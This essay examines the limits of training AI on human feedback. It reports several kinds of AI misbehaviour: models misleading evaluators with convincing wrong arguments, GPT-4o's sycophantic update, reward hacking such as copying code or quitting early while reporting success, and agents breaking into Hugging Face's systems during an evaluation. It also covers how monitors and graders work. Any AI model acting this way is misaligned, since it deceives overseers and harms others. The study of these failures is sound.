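A robot can earn reward for a false explanation of its behaviour if the explanation sounds sensible to the person judging it. The same can happen with any behaviour that people judge, and this is the most serious objection to learning from their judgements. Approval, like a hand-written reward, is a stand-in for what people value, so an agent trained on it may learn to exploit the evaluator's errors instead of flaws in a written rule.

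Suppose an owner wants a clean bedroom. She judges it by a glance from the doorway, and the robot trains on a reward model that predicts her verdicts. This can go wrong in several ways:

- She approves of mopping the wooden floor because she doesn't know that water ruins it.
- The reward model gives a high score to an empty room with all the furniture piled up in the hall, because she has never judged a room like that.
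- The robot pushes everything under the bed, where she can't see it.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes what people truly want, what they approve of when short of time, and what a reward model predicts they will approve of. The agent optimises only the prediction. If the owner sees the furniture in the hall, her complaint can correct the reward model, but asking her again about the floor or the bed would only produce the same answer.

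### Mistakes with a pattern

The Bradley–Terry formula allows for human error, but only if it is random and doesn't consistently favour the worse option. Such errors average out as the answers accumulate. Researchers call the version for any number of options the *Boltzmann* model.

Lindner and El-Assady (2022), in *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions*, argue that this model is too simple. A novice can't judge everything an expert can, and a doctor may check a medical system more carefully than most people check a phone assistant. People also learn, tire and lose interest while giving feedback. Their position paper mostly sets out questions for psychologists and computer scientists. They welcome one benchmark that simulates evaluators with systematic faults, such as giving too much weight to whatever they saw last, but note that it isn't based on data from people.

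False beliefs about the world are one source of systematic error. Shaheen, West and Zhang (2026), in *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning*, studied them in a randomised trial with 211 people. Each participant helped plan a route for Elfie, an elf who has to cross a grid full of holes to reach a cookie. The researchers told some participants that the ground was stable and others that it was slippery and sloped towards the holes. Everyone had the same goal. Nobody saw Elfie walk a planned route, so participants couldn't check whether the description was true.

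People who believed the ground was slippery favoured routes that would be best on slippery ground. On average, the change in belief shifted their feedback by 0.46 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.28 to 0.65). The researchers found no sign that the effect depended on whether people compared two routes, dragged a route into a better shape or placed obstacles to make Elfie stop and replan. Engineers therefore can't expect to avoid the problem by switching from comparisons to corrections.

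The instructions also had an effect that the measured beliefs don't explain. Among people who had first seen pictures of ice, this was the larger part of the instructions' total effect. Some may have taken the warning as a hint about which answer the researchers wanted, although they had worded it as a description of the ground to discourage this.

People avoid edges they think are slippery. If the ground is actually stable and an algorithm learning from their feedback assumes they know this, it can explain their detours only as noise or as a preference for longer routes. More feedback would make it more confident in the wrong explanation. The study doesn't show how much harm this does, because the researchers didn't train an agent on the feedback. Their instructions were also blunter than most real misunderstandings, and nearly all the participants came from one university.

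A natural response is to model what people believe as well as what they want. Shaheen and colleagues cite a method by Gong and Zhang that estimates both together, and report that ignoring false beliefs can lead an algorithm to infer the opposite of someone's real preference. But the same feedback often fits several combinations of belief and desire, which is the problem Armstrong and Mindermann describe. According to Lindner and El-Assady, attempts to learn people's biases from data have had mixed results.

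Correcting the belief may be easier than modelling it. An owner who learns that water ruins wooden floors will stop approving of the mop. Letting her learn by watching the robot is less reliable, because a cautious person may stop it before it takes the action that would prove her wrong. Engineers could also ask her directly what she believes. Participants in the trial rated, from 1 to 5, how likely Elfie was to slip, and a question like that takes a few seconds.

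### Optimising a learned reward too far

Even if the owner's judgement is perfect, the reward model only approximates it, and heavy optimisation exploits the model's errors. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect in language models. They needed far more human judgements than they could afford, so they used a large reward model in place of the human judge. They trained smaller reward models on its choices, optimised language models against the smaller models, and checked the results with the large one.

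They measured how far training had moved a policy by its *KL divergence* from the starting policy. This is zero when the two policies give every answer the same probability, and it grows as the trained policy favours answers that the starting policy would seldom give. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the judge's score after reinforcement learning followed the curve

gain = d(α − β ln d).

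Roughly, α sets how fast the score rises at first, and β sets how fast the reward model's errors reduce the gain. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, the gain peaks at 1.36 when d = 2.7 and falls to zero at d = 7.4. Beyond that, the agent is worse than before training started. The smaller reward model's score keeps rising throughout, so an engineer who watches only that score will see steady progress.

The curve turns down because training moves the policy towards answers unlike those the judge compared. If the longer answer was better in every comparison, the reward model may learn to reward length even when the extra length no longer helps. Similarly, agents whose evaluators had seen only early, clumsy play ended up in endless *Pong* rallies.

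Larger reward models had a smaller β, so they withstood more optimisation. More data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models did little better than chance. A larger policy did not over-optimise more than a smaller one, which is mildly reassuring, though Gao and colleagues tried only two sizes. They also warn that the curve may not hold for systems that can deliberately manipulate the reward model, which their systems could not do.

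Some newer methods skip the separate reward model and adjust the policy directly to fit the comparisons, but they also over-optimise. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the same curve fits these methods when the language model GPT-4 is the judge. Correcting for answer length did not stop the over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

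### Staying close or asking again

The usual remedy is to penalise the policy for moving away from its starting point, by subtracting a multiple of the KL divergence from the reward. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, this worked like stopping the training early. The judge's score depended on how far the policy had moved, and the penalty didn't improve the score at any given distance. They caution that this result may depend on the training settings. If it holds, a penalty helps only when engineers know roughly where to stop.

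Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, relate the stopping point to the amount of data. They treat training as a choice among possible answers whose quality follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. A dataset of M comparisons can involve at most 2M different answers, and it carries no information about any others. Even the best of N random draws from a bell curve beats the average by only about σ√(2 ln N). If K is the permitted KL divergence and p is the fraction of all answers that are relevant to a given question, the gain can't exceed

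σ√(2 min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}).

The smaller of the two terms sets the limit. Once K exceeds what the data can support, extra freedom to stray is useless and probably harmful, so K should grow only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. The returns on data also shrink quickly. If every answer is relevant to every question (p = 1), going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the limit by only 38%.

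To test this, Aouad and colleagues trained reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons from a much larger model. For the smallest reward models, a curve based on √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the best gain, compared with 99.0% for one based on ln M and 57.1% for a straight line. These results are strong evidence of diminishing returns, but they don't settle the exact formula. The researchers selected or reweighted existing answers and used a model as the judge. They have not yet tested the formula on human preferences or on policies trained in the usual way.

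They also repeated the test with noisy judgements, in which 33.6% of the labels differed from the judge's true ranking. The gain still grew with the amount of data in much the same way. But this noise followed the Bradley–Terry formula, so it had no consistent direction, and the result is not evidence that the gain would hold up under errors like those of Elfie's planners.

Another remedy is to collect fresh judgements on what the current policy does. Gao and colleagues work out what this should achieve if training covers the distance d in k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each. Assuming that α and β stay the same and the distances add up,

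gain = d(α − β ln d + β ln k).

With the same values of α and β as before, four rounds make a large difference:

| Distance d | Gain with one round | Gain with four rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 2.7 | 1.36 | 3.24 |
| 5 | 0.98 | 4.44 |
| 7.4 | 0 | 5.12 |
| 10 | −1.51 | 5.42 |

The peak moves from 2.7 to 10.9, four times as far. More rounds can't help indefinitely, because the formula breaks down when each round covers a very short distance. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) tested repeated rounds in simulation, again with a model as judge. Over-optimisation shrank from round to round, but the improvement began to level off after three rounds and the problem never disappeared. Starting each round from the original policy was most robust, though it left less freedom to optimise.

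This is good evidence for consulting the human judge during training, at least when the judge is right. Fresh judgements bring the reward model closer to the judge's views, but a judge who checks the work only at a glance will give the same mistaken verdict in every round. Gao and colleagues call this the main limitation of their work, because people may choose options that only appear to match what they want.

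### Learning to look good

Gao and colleagues illustrate the point with a robotic hand from Christiano and colleagues' 2017 work, which learned from human feedback to only appear to grasp a ball. In a flat image, a hand in front of a ball can look much like a hand around it. Training reinforces whatever people approve of, so the robot could learn this without any intention to deceive. A second camera or a sensor in the fingers would have shown the evaluators that the hand wasn't holding the ball.

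A misleading written argument is harder to check than a misleading camera view. Wen and colleagues trained language models to write short programs and to answer two-option questions about long passages, with an argument for each answer. People judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which were which. They had three minutes for each answer and ten for each program, and earned more for correct judgements.

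| Task and training reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Wrong outputs accepted before training | Wrong outputs accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Questions, reward model for this task | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Approval rose in every case, but the outputs were hardly more often correct. With the reward model built for the question task, people misjudged 58.5% of the trained model's answers, which is worse than chance. This wasn't for lack of effort, since they used the full three minutes on the questions both before and after the model was trained, and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model.

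The trained models invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Their faulty programs were harder to read, so evaluators relied on a few tests of their own, all of which these programs could pass. When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded models for being correct, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem, not reinforcement learning in general.

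The programming result is weaker evidence against human judgement than it looks, because the reward used no human judgements. A program earned reward if it passed the two simplest tests in the benchmark. Wen and colleagues chose this rule because their evaluators typically wrote two or three simple tests, and its results correlated with people's judgements (0.59) almost as well as those judgements correlated with one another (0.63). But it is still a poor hand-written rule, so critics of hand-written rewards could cite the same result.

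In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll raise a more serious doubt. They reviewed the original code and concluded that much of the result may be due to major bugs that made the training unrealistic and very easy to hack. When they corrected one of the experiments, they found no support for the original claims. They acknowledge in the blog version that they have only partial evidence that the corrections overturn the findings.

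The figures in the table are therefore a poor measure of how much ordinary RLHF misleads people. But if the bugs affected only the training, the study still shows that experienced, motivated people can accept many more wrong answers without noticing. In a forum version of the critique, Chandna and colleagues also stress that standard training relies on feedback from annotators, which differs in important ways from user feedback.

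### The flattering update

User feedback contributed to a failure at OpenAI in April 2025, when an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, made it sycophantic, meaning that it tended to please people at the expense of honesty or good advice. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that flattered people, fuelled their anger, confirmed their doubts and urged them to act on impulse. The company began to withdraw the update three days after completing its release.

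The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In an early assessment, OpenAI said it believed that this and several other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Its account includes no experiment that isolates the effect of the ratings, but the explanation is plausible because people can easily give a thumbs-up to a reply that merely agrees with them.

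These users approved of replies they enjoyed, and nobody had to mislead them about a fact to get that approval. Gabriel's distinction between preferences and interests implies that what people enjoy in the moment can differ from what is good for them. In its first note on the episode, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But the company's automated tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it, so OpenAI released it. OpenAI now calls this the wrong decision and says it will let qualitative concerns block a release even when the measurements look good. The case therefore counts against treating all approval alike, but it doesn't show that human judgement is useless.

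### Judging by the consequences

If people judge the robot's work too soon, one remedy is to have them wait. The owner might rate the bedroom on Saturday, after she has looked for her shoes under the bed. But waiting slows the training, and by Saturday the robot has done so many things that it is hard to tell which of them caused the problem.

*RLHS* (2025) shows evaluators a simulation of what happens next before they rate a response, so they don't have to wait for the real outcome. The method trains chatbots that act as consultants, whose advice can please a customer at first and disappoint her later. In three such tasks and in experiments with people, chatbots trained this way served users significantly better than those trained on immediate feedback, and user satisfaction stayed high. This is encouraging because the method addresses the cause of the problem, which is evaluators' lack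 of information about the outcome.

The paper concedes that a simple simulation may miss the effects of long and complicated chains of events. The method also depends on the simulation including the events that would reveal a problem. If nobody looks under the bed in the simulated week, the owner will approve of the room despite the hidden mess, just as she did from the doorway.

Wen and colleagues adapted a detector that looks inside a model for signs of deception. It had been almost perfect at spotting faulty programs from a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write them, but it did little better than guessing on Wen and colleagues' own models. A detector that works on deliberately trained deception may therefore miss misleading behaviour that arises unintentionally.

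### When a person is harder to fool than a rule

A person is harder to exploit than a written reward when the bad behaviour is visible. Anyone watching the racing boat would soon stop rewarding it for going in circles. Wen and colleagues add that an agent normally trains against a model of people's approval, which it never observes directly. A trick that scores well with the model may not work on people, who can then reject the result before it does harm.

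That protection lasts only while people keep watching the robot. If the owner answers one batch of questions and leaves, the robot can exploit mistakes in the reward model as freely as it could exploit mistakes in a written rule.

Human evaluators are easier to exploit when they don't have enough time to tell good work from bad. The programming benchmark has an average of 34 tests per problem, far more than the evaluators wrote for themselves, and fatigue and flattery don't affect the test results. Where such a thorough check exists, replacing it with someone's opinion makes the reward worse.

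Most real tasks have some parts that a formula can check and others that only people can judge, so engineers will usually want both formulas and human judgement. They then have to decide how much weight to give each. The GPT-4o update suggests this is easy to get wrong, since OpenAI had found users' ratings useful in many cases. Engineers also have to choose whose judgement to trust. The users in OpenAI's trial pressed a button, while the testers who sensed that something was off were experienced staff who spend a significant amount of time with each new model.

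## When there is too much for people to judge

OpenAI's expert testers sensed that something was off about the flattering version of GPT-4o, but testers can examine only a tiny share of what a large training run produces. Suppose an agent goes through ten million training episodes and people check 1% of them, at 30 seconds each. Checking those 100,000 episodes would take 833 hours, or about 21 weeks for one person working full time.

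Even then, the check could easily miss a serious danger. If the agent does something dangerous in one episode in 100,000, the whole run contains about 100 such episodes. A random 1% check includes one of them on average, with a 37% chance of including none.

Some work is also too hard for people to judge, even when there is little of it. Anyone can see whether a robot put a plate away, so a firm with enough money could hire people to watch every episode. Hiring more people doesn't help if the agent has written a long mathematical proof that none of them can follow.

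The main responses to these two problems leave people with quite different jobs:

| Response | Fewer judgements? | Easier judgements? | What people still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask only about informative cases | Yes | No | Judge the selected cases |
| Let a reward model stand in for people | Yes | No | Judge the examples it learns from |
| Have AI systems help people judge | Not necessarily | Yes, if the help is good | Make the final judgement |
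| Have AI systems judge by written principles | Yes | Yes | Write the principles and set priorities |
| Check results automatically | Yes | Yes, where a check exists | Write the tasks and the checks |

### Asking fewer questions

A system can choose its questions by training several reward models on the same answers and asking about cases where they disagree. Suppose three models predict the chance that a robot's owner will prefer the first of two clips. If they give 97%, 96% and 98%, her answer will probably teach them little. The same is true if all three give about 50% because the clips show two equally tidy shelves, since she probably doesn't mind which she gets. But if the first clip shows the robot lifting the cat off the table, the second shows it leaving the cat there, and the models give 15%, 55% and 90%, at least one model is badly wrong and her answer will help to show which.

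If such a method made each dangerous episode 20 times more likely to reach a person, people would see an average of 20 in the same 833 hours instead of one. But models trained on the same answers can share a mistake. If the answers came from an owner who only glances in from the doorway, the models will all give a high score to a room with the mess pushed under the bed. Because the models agree, the system will never flag the room for review. Christiano and colleagues found that choosing clips by disagreement sometimes worked worse than choosing at random, so it seems sensible to choose some clips at random.

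A reward model saves much more work, because a few thousand comparisons can be enough to train it, however many episodes the agent goes through, and the benefit of further comparisons falls quickly. For the ordinary quality of an agent's work, the amount people would have to judge is therefore a weaker objection than the 833 hours suggest.

The case for human oversight remains strong when dangers are rare. A model that is right about 99.99% of episodes can still be wrong about every dangerous one, if those are rare enough. An agent in training may also find the model's mistakes, as the *Road Runner* agent did with the Blocker.

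### Machines that help people judge

Neither method helps a person who can't judge the cases she is shown. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike and colleagues, 2018) proposes training agents to help. Its example is an agent that writes novels. To reward it properly, a person would have to read each novel in full and assess its quality, which is difficult and very expensive.

In *recursive reward modeling*, she would get help from agents that people had trained on simpler tasks:

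1. People train an agent, A₁, on something they can judge unaided, such as summarising a chapter.
2. A₁ helps them judge the work of A₂, which has a harder task, such as finding contradictions in a plot.
3. A₂ helps them judge A₃, and so on, with each agent helping to train the next.

The person still makes the final judgement, much as a manager decides from her staff's reports. The paper itself compares this arrangement to human organisations.

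The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) points out that the method relies on the assumption that evaluating a result is easier than producing it. This is often true. Checking a completed sudoku takes a minute or two, while solving it may take an hour. It is less clear for computer security, where writing a working program may be easier than being sure that no attacker can break it.

A helper's mistakes can also spread. If the agent that looks for contradictions misses a certain kind, people will reward novels that contain it, and the agent that writes them may later help people judge something else.

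Recent experiments give some support to the idea of helping people judge, but each tested only one helper. Simulated consequences in RLHS helped evaluators train better chatbots, and Merker and colleagues' messages helped people teach a robot. But those messages were always correct, so the experiments couldn't show what people would do with a helper that was sometimes wrong.

### Judging by written principles

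People can also write down principles and leave the individual judgements to a language model. This almost completely removes the limit on how many answers can be judged, since a model can score millions overnight if someone pays for the computing. It may also help with difficult cases if the model knows more than the available people.

The people who write the principles are doing something close to reward design. They decide before training what should count and how much. Suppose a household robot earns points under three principles, each scored from 0 to 1: it clears the table (weight 3), it works quickly (weight 2) and it is considerate (weight 1). If someone is still eating, the robot can take her plate or wait:

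- Taking the plate earns 3 + 2 + 0 = 5.
- Waiting earns 3 + 0 + 1 = 4.

All three principles are reasonable, but the robot learns to snatch plates. The weight on consideration has to be more than 2 to prevent this, and few people would work that out before seeing the robot snatch a plate. A missing principle also causes trouble, as it did for the engineer who forgot the kitchen.

The return to reward design is only partial, because a principle can use words that no engineer could turn into a formula. An ordinary reward function can't use "move naturally", but a model that judges video might apply it to the flailing humanoids. People still have to think of everything they want, decide how much each thing matters, and trust the model to interpret their words correctly.

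Gaebler and colleagues, whose readable reward for chatbots uses this approach, set requirements for their criteria that any reward designer could use. The list should cover a broad range of behaviour, because changing one weight may have uncontrolled effects on behaviour the list leaves out. Each criterion should describe a single behaviour, and a higher score should always mean more of it, so they score overly harsh and overly soft feedback separately rather than at opposite ends of one scale. The criteria went through several rounds of review for gaps, overlaps and ambiguous rules.

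People did very little of the judging in their experiments. The model being trained both scored the answers and supplied the rankings that set the initial weights. The researchers also left out most of the criteria, many of which concerned behaviour that rarely or never came up in the tests and so gave little information for estimating weights. That was reasonable for an experiment, but in a real system the rare behaviour may matter most, and someone would have to set the weights for it by hand.

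Written criteria can keep out some of the human prejudice found in collected judgements. When Gaebler and colleagues used preference labels with a gender bias, standard reward models largely reproduced it, while rewards based on the criteria passed on much less of it. They also make clear that their method does not determine which priorities a model should have, so people still have to choose them.

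### Answers a program can check

In mathematics and programming, a program can often check the answer, so training needs neither a person nor a language model to judge it. The program can compare the solution to an equation with the known answer, verify every step of a proof written in a formal language, or run new code on a set of tests. These checks are inexpensive, and their accuracy doesn't decline with repetition. They can also be used on work that is too hard for people to check. A mathematician who can't follow a proof may still be able to rely on the checker if she understands the statement being proved.

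People still have to choose the problems and write the checks, and a check can be incomplete in the same way as any other reward. Suppose an agent has to write a program that sorts a list, and the check tests only whether the output is in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list passes. The engineer can add a rule that the output must contain the same items as the input, but first she has to notice that it is missing. OpenAI's coding model exploited a gap of this kind in much larger tests when it learned to make programs quit early and report success.

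A program that checks only the final answer to a calculation can also give full reward to faulty reasoning, such as two mistakes that cancel out. Most of what people want from a household robot or an adviser can't be checked against a known answer. Automatic checks therefore give people more time for other judgements but don't make those judgements easier.

### Replacing a robot's supervisor

Automatic rules can replace people in both grading and correcting a robot. Liu et al. complained of the human bottleneck in robot training and built AutoSERL, a system that replaces the operator's live corrections with rules based on a single demonstration.

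A person first shows the robot how to do the task, keeping a safe distance from obstacles. As the robot practises, the system compares the position of the robot's hand with a moving section of the recorded path. If the hand is more than 2 cm from the nearest point in that section, and returning to the point wouldn't take it backwards, the system guides it to within 5 mm of the point. If the robot seems stuck near the object, the system moves it back to a safe point and replays part of the demonstration. In the main experiments, the corrections stop for good once the robot completes an attempt with fewer than ten corrections.

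Liu et al. compared AutoSERL with HIL-SERL, in which a person makes the corrections, and with SERL, an earlier system without corrections. HIL-SERL and SERL started with 20 demonstrations for each task. The table shows how long AutoSERL and HIL-SERL trained before they succeeded in all 50 test attempts, and how often SERL succeeded after training for as long as AutoSERL.

| Task | AutoSERL, minutes | HIL-SERL, minutes | SERL, successes out of 50 |
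|---|---|---|---|
| Inserting a USB plug | 8 | 6 | 20 |
| Inserting a power plug | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Hanging up a clothes hanger | 33 | 48 | 0 |
| Hanging up correction tape | 25 | 60 | 6 |
| Hanging up a spoon | 35 | 70 | 0 |
| Opening a drawer | 45 | 45 | 0 |

AutoSERL was at least as fast as the human operator on five of the six tasks. In the power-plug task, the robot improved on the demonstration it was given, learning to finish in 54 steps instead of 99.

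The rules need careful design, though. When the researchers removed the recovery from stuck positions but kept the guidance, the robot did worse than under SERL, because the guidance could lead it into positions where it was about to fail. When they left the corrections on throughout the drawer task, the robot improved and then got worse. They suggest it came to rely on the corrections.

AutoSERL also needs more from people than one demonstration. Someone has to choose the recovery points by replaying the recording, and engineers have to set the distances at which the system steps in. People no longer had to hold the controller, but they still provided the rewards by judging whether the plug was in the socket and marking success by hand.

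The tests were also much simpler than a home. Each involved one object in the robot's hand and one target, and in the main comparison nothing changed position between attempts. In a separate test with the power plug, AutoSERL handled starting positions up to 3 cm away in each direction. But Liu et al. acknowledge that one recorded path can't guide a robot out of every kind of failure. For example, the path contains no information about what to do if a toddler walks up to the table during the task, whereas a human supervisor would probably stop the arm even without having planned for it.

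### How OpenAI combines the signals

A large laboratory can use several of these methods. OpenAI drew on user ratings for the GPT-4o update and automatic tests for its coding model. It also uses *graders*, which Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* describes as language models that read transcripts and produce scores that inform the reward.

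The Indian Express article *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* summarises guidelines that OpenAI published in September 2026. Under the guidelines, AI agents should clean up the training data alongside manual review, and engineers should tune graders to penalise attempts to cheat. Graders should not see a model's step-by-step reasoning, so that training doesn't teach the model to disguise it. This rule is easy to break by accident, as happened in the training discussed in the OpenAI post that Redwood Research reviewed, where graders had scored that reasoning.

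In this arrangement, people decide what the graders should look for, check some of the data and handle what the automatic systems flag. They judge only a small fraction of the agent's behaviour themselves. This is still human-in-the-loop training if their decisions change what the agent learns during the run, but it is very different from an owner comparing two clips of her robot.

### The Hugging Face incident

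In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a cybersecurity evaluation, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

The incident shows how much an automatic score can leave out. Wijk and colleagues, from the research nonprofits METR and Redwood Research, concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the evaluation, and these tasks accounted for much of the activity. An agent that correctly reports that a task is impossible gets no credit if the scorer only rewards solutions. OpenAI is now expanding its use of graders that assess how an agent worked as well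 as whether it finished, and reward it for identifying a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely.

It is much weaker evidence about human feedback during training. OpenAI was evaluating the agents at the time, and nobody compared them with agents that had received more human feedback. It is indirectly relevant to training, because OpenAI found that complex cheating had become more common during a training run that contributed to the main model, and that training had reinforced it. In another case, an agent that was supposed to recreate a piece of software copied the original into its submission and received a high reward. A person who recognised the copy would surely have refused the reward, but might never have seen it among millions of episodes.

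Having people present might not have been enough either. An OpenAI team noticed warning signs in late May, but the leaders who dealt with a related security problem in early July didn't know how significant those signs were. OpenAI also had automated monitors that read models' written reasoning, but had not run them on this evaluation. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate may be too optimistic, because OpenAI has since improved its monitoring using what it learned from the incident.

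Some protection required no extra human judgement. In a later test, the instructions and surrounding software from the public version of ChatGPT could reduce the models' tendency to compromise computer systems more than 100-fold.

The investigators had six days at OpenAI's offices to review more than a thousand extremely long transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. According to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026), they reported that a manual analysis would have been "completely infeasible" in that time. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the incident, and could not rule out that it had lied to them.

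In this real case, AI systems helped people to judge, but not very well. Wijk told reporters that the analysis was often swayed by the agents' own reasoning and called it "very credulous", according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. Recursive reward modelling would have the same weakness if a helper believed whatever the agent under review wrote about itself. But without help, three people could have read only a small part of the material, so the investigation is a reason to improve such helpers rather than abandon them.

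### Alerts and safety cases

OpenAI now requires monitoring of its more capable models' written reasoning in all training and evaluation that involves tools. The monitors page researchers and security engineers when a model does something dangerous. For the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The company eventually aims for severe problems to trigger a shutdown automatically.

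Reviewing the episodes a monitor flags can be a far better use of people's time than checking episodes at random. If 100 of the ten million episodes are dangerous, as before, and a monitor catches 99% of those and wrongly flags one harmless episode in a thousand, it raises about 10,100 alerts, of which 99 are real. At 30 seconds each, people could review them all in about 84 hours, a tenth of the average time random checking needed to find one dangerous episode. But only about one alert in a hundred would be real, and someone who has dismissed 99 false alarms in a row may well dismiss the next alert even if it is real.

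OpenAI has also proposed giving people something more manageable to judge than millions of episodes. In September 2026, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a *safety case*, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used such arguments. OpenAI would apply them earlier, to training, but it calls them an aspiration and accepts that making them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power will be hard.

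A reviewer can read one argument, ask for more evidence and refuse to let the training continue. She can do this without watching the episodes, but she has to decide whether to trust the monitors, graders and tests that checked them. If the argument is that monitors found no dangerous behaviour, she needs to know how often they miss it, which people can measure by planting known examples and counting how many the monitors catch.

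In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reported that the company had introduced safety cases and that its new requirements were slowing model releases. A company that both writes and approves its own safety cases has an obvious conflict of interest. OpenAI has signed agreements with four outside assessors, whose work is meant to complement the safety cases. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that they have less access than employees, although Sam Altman, the company's head, had promised them the same.
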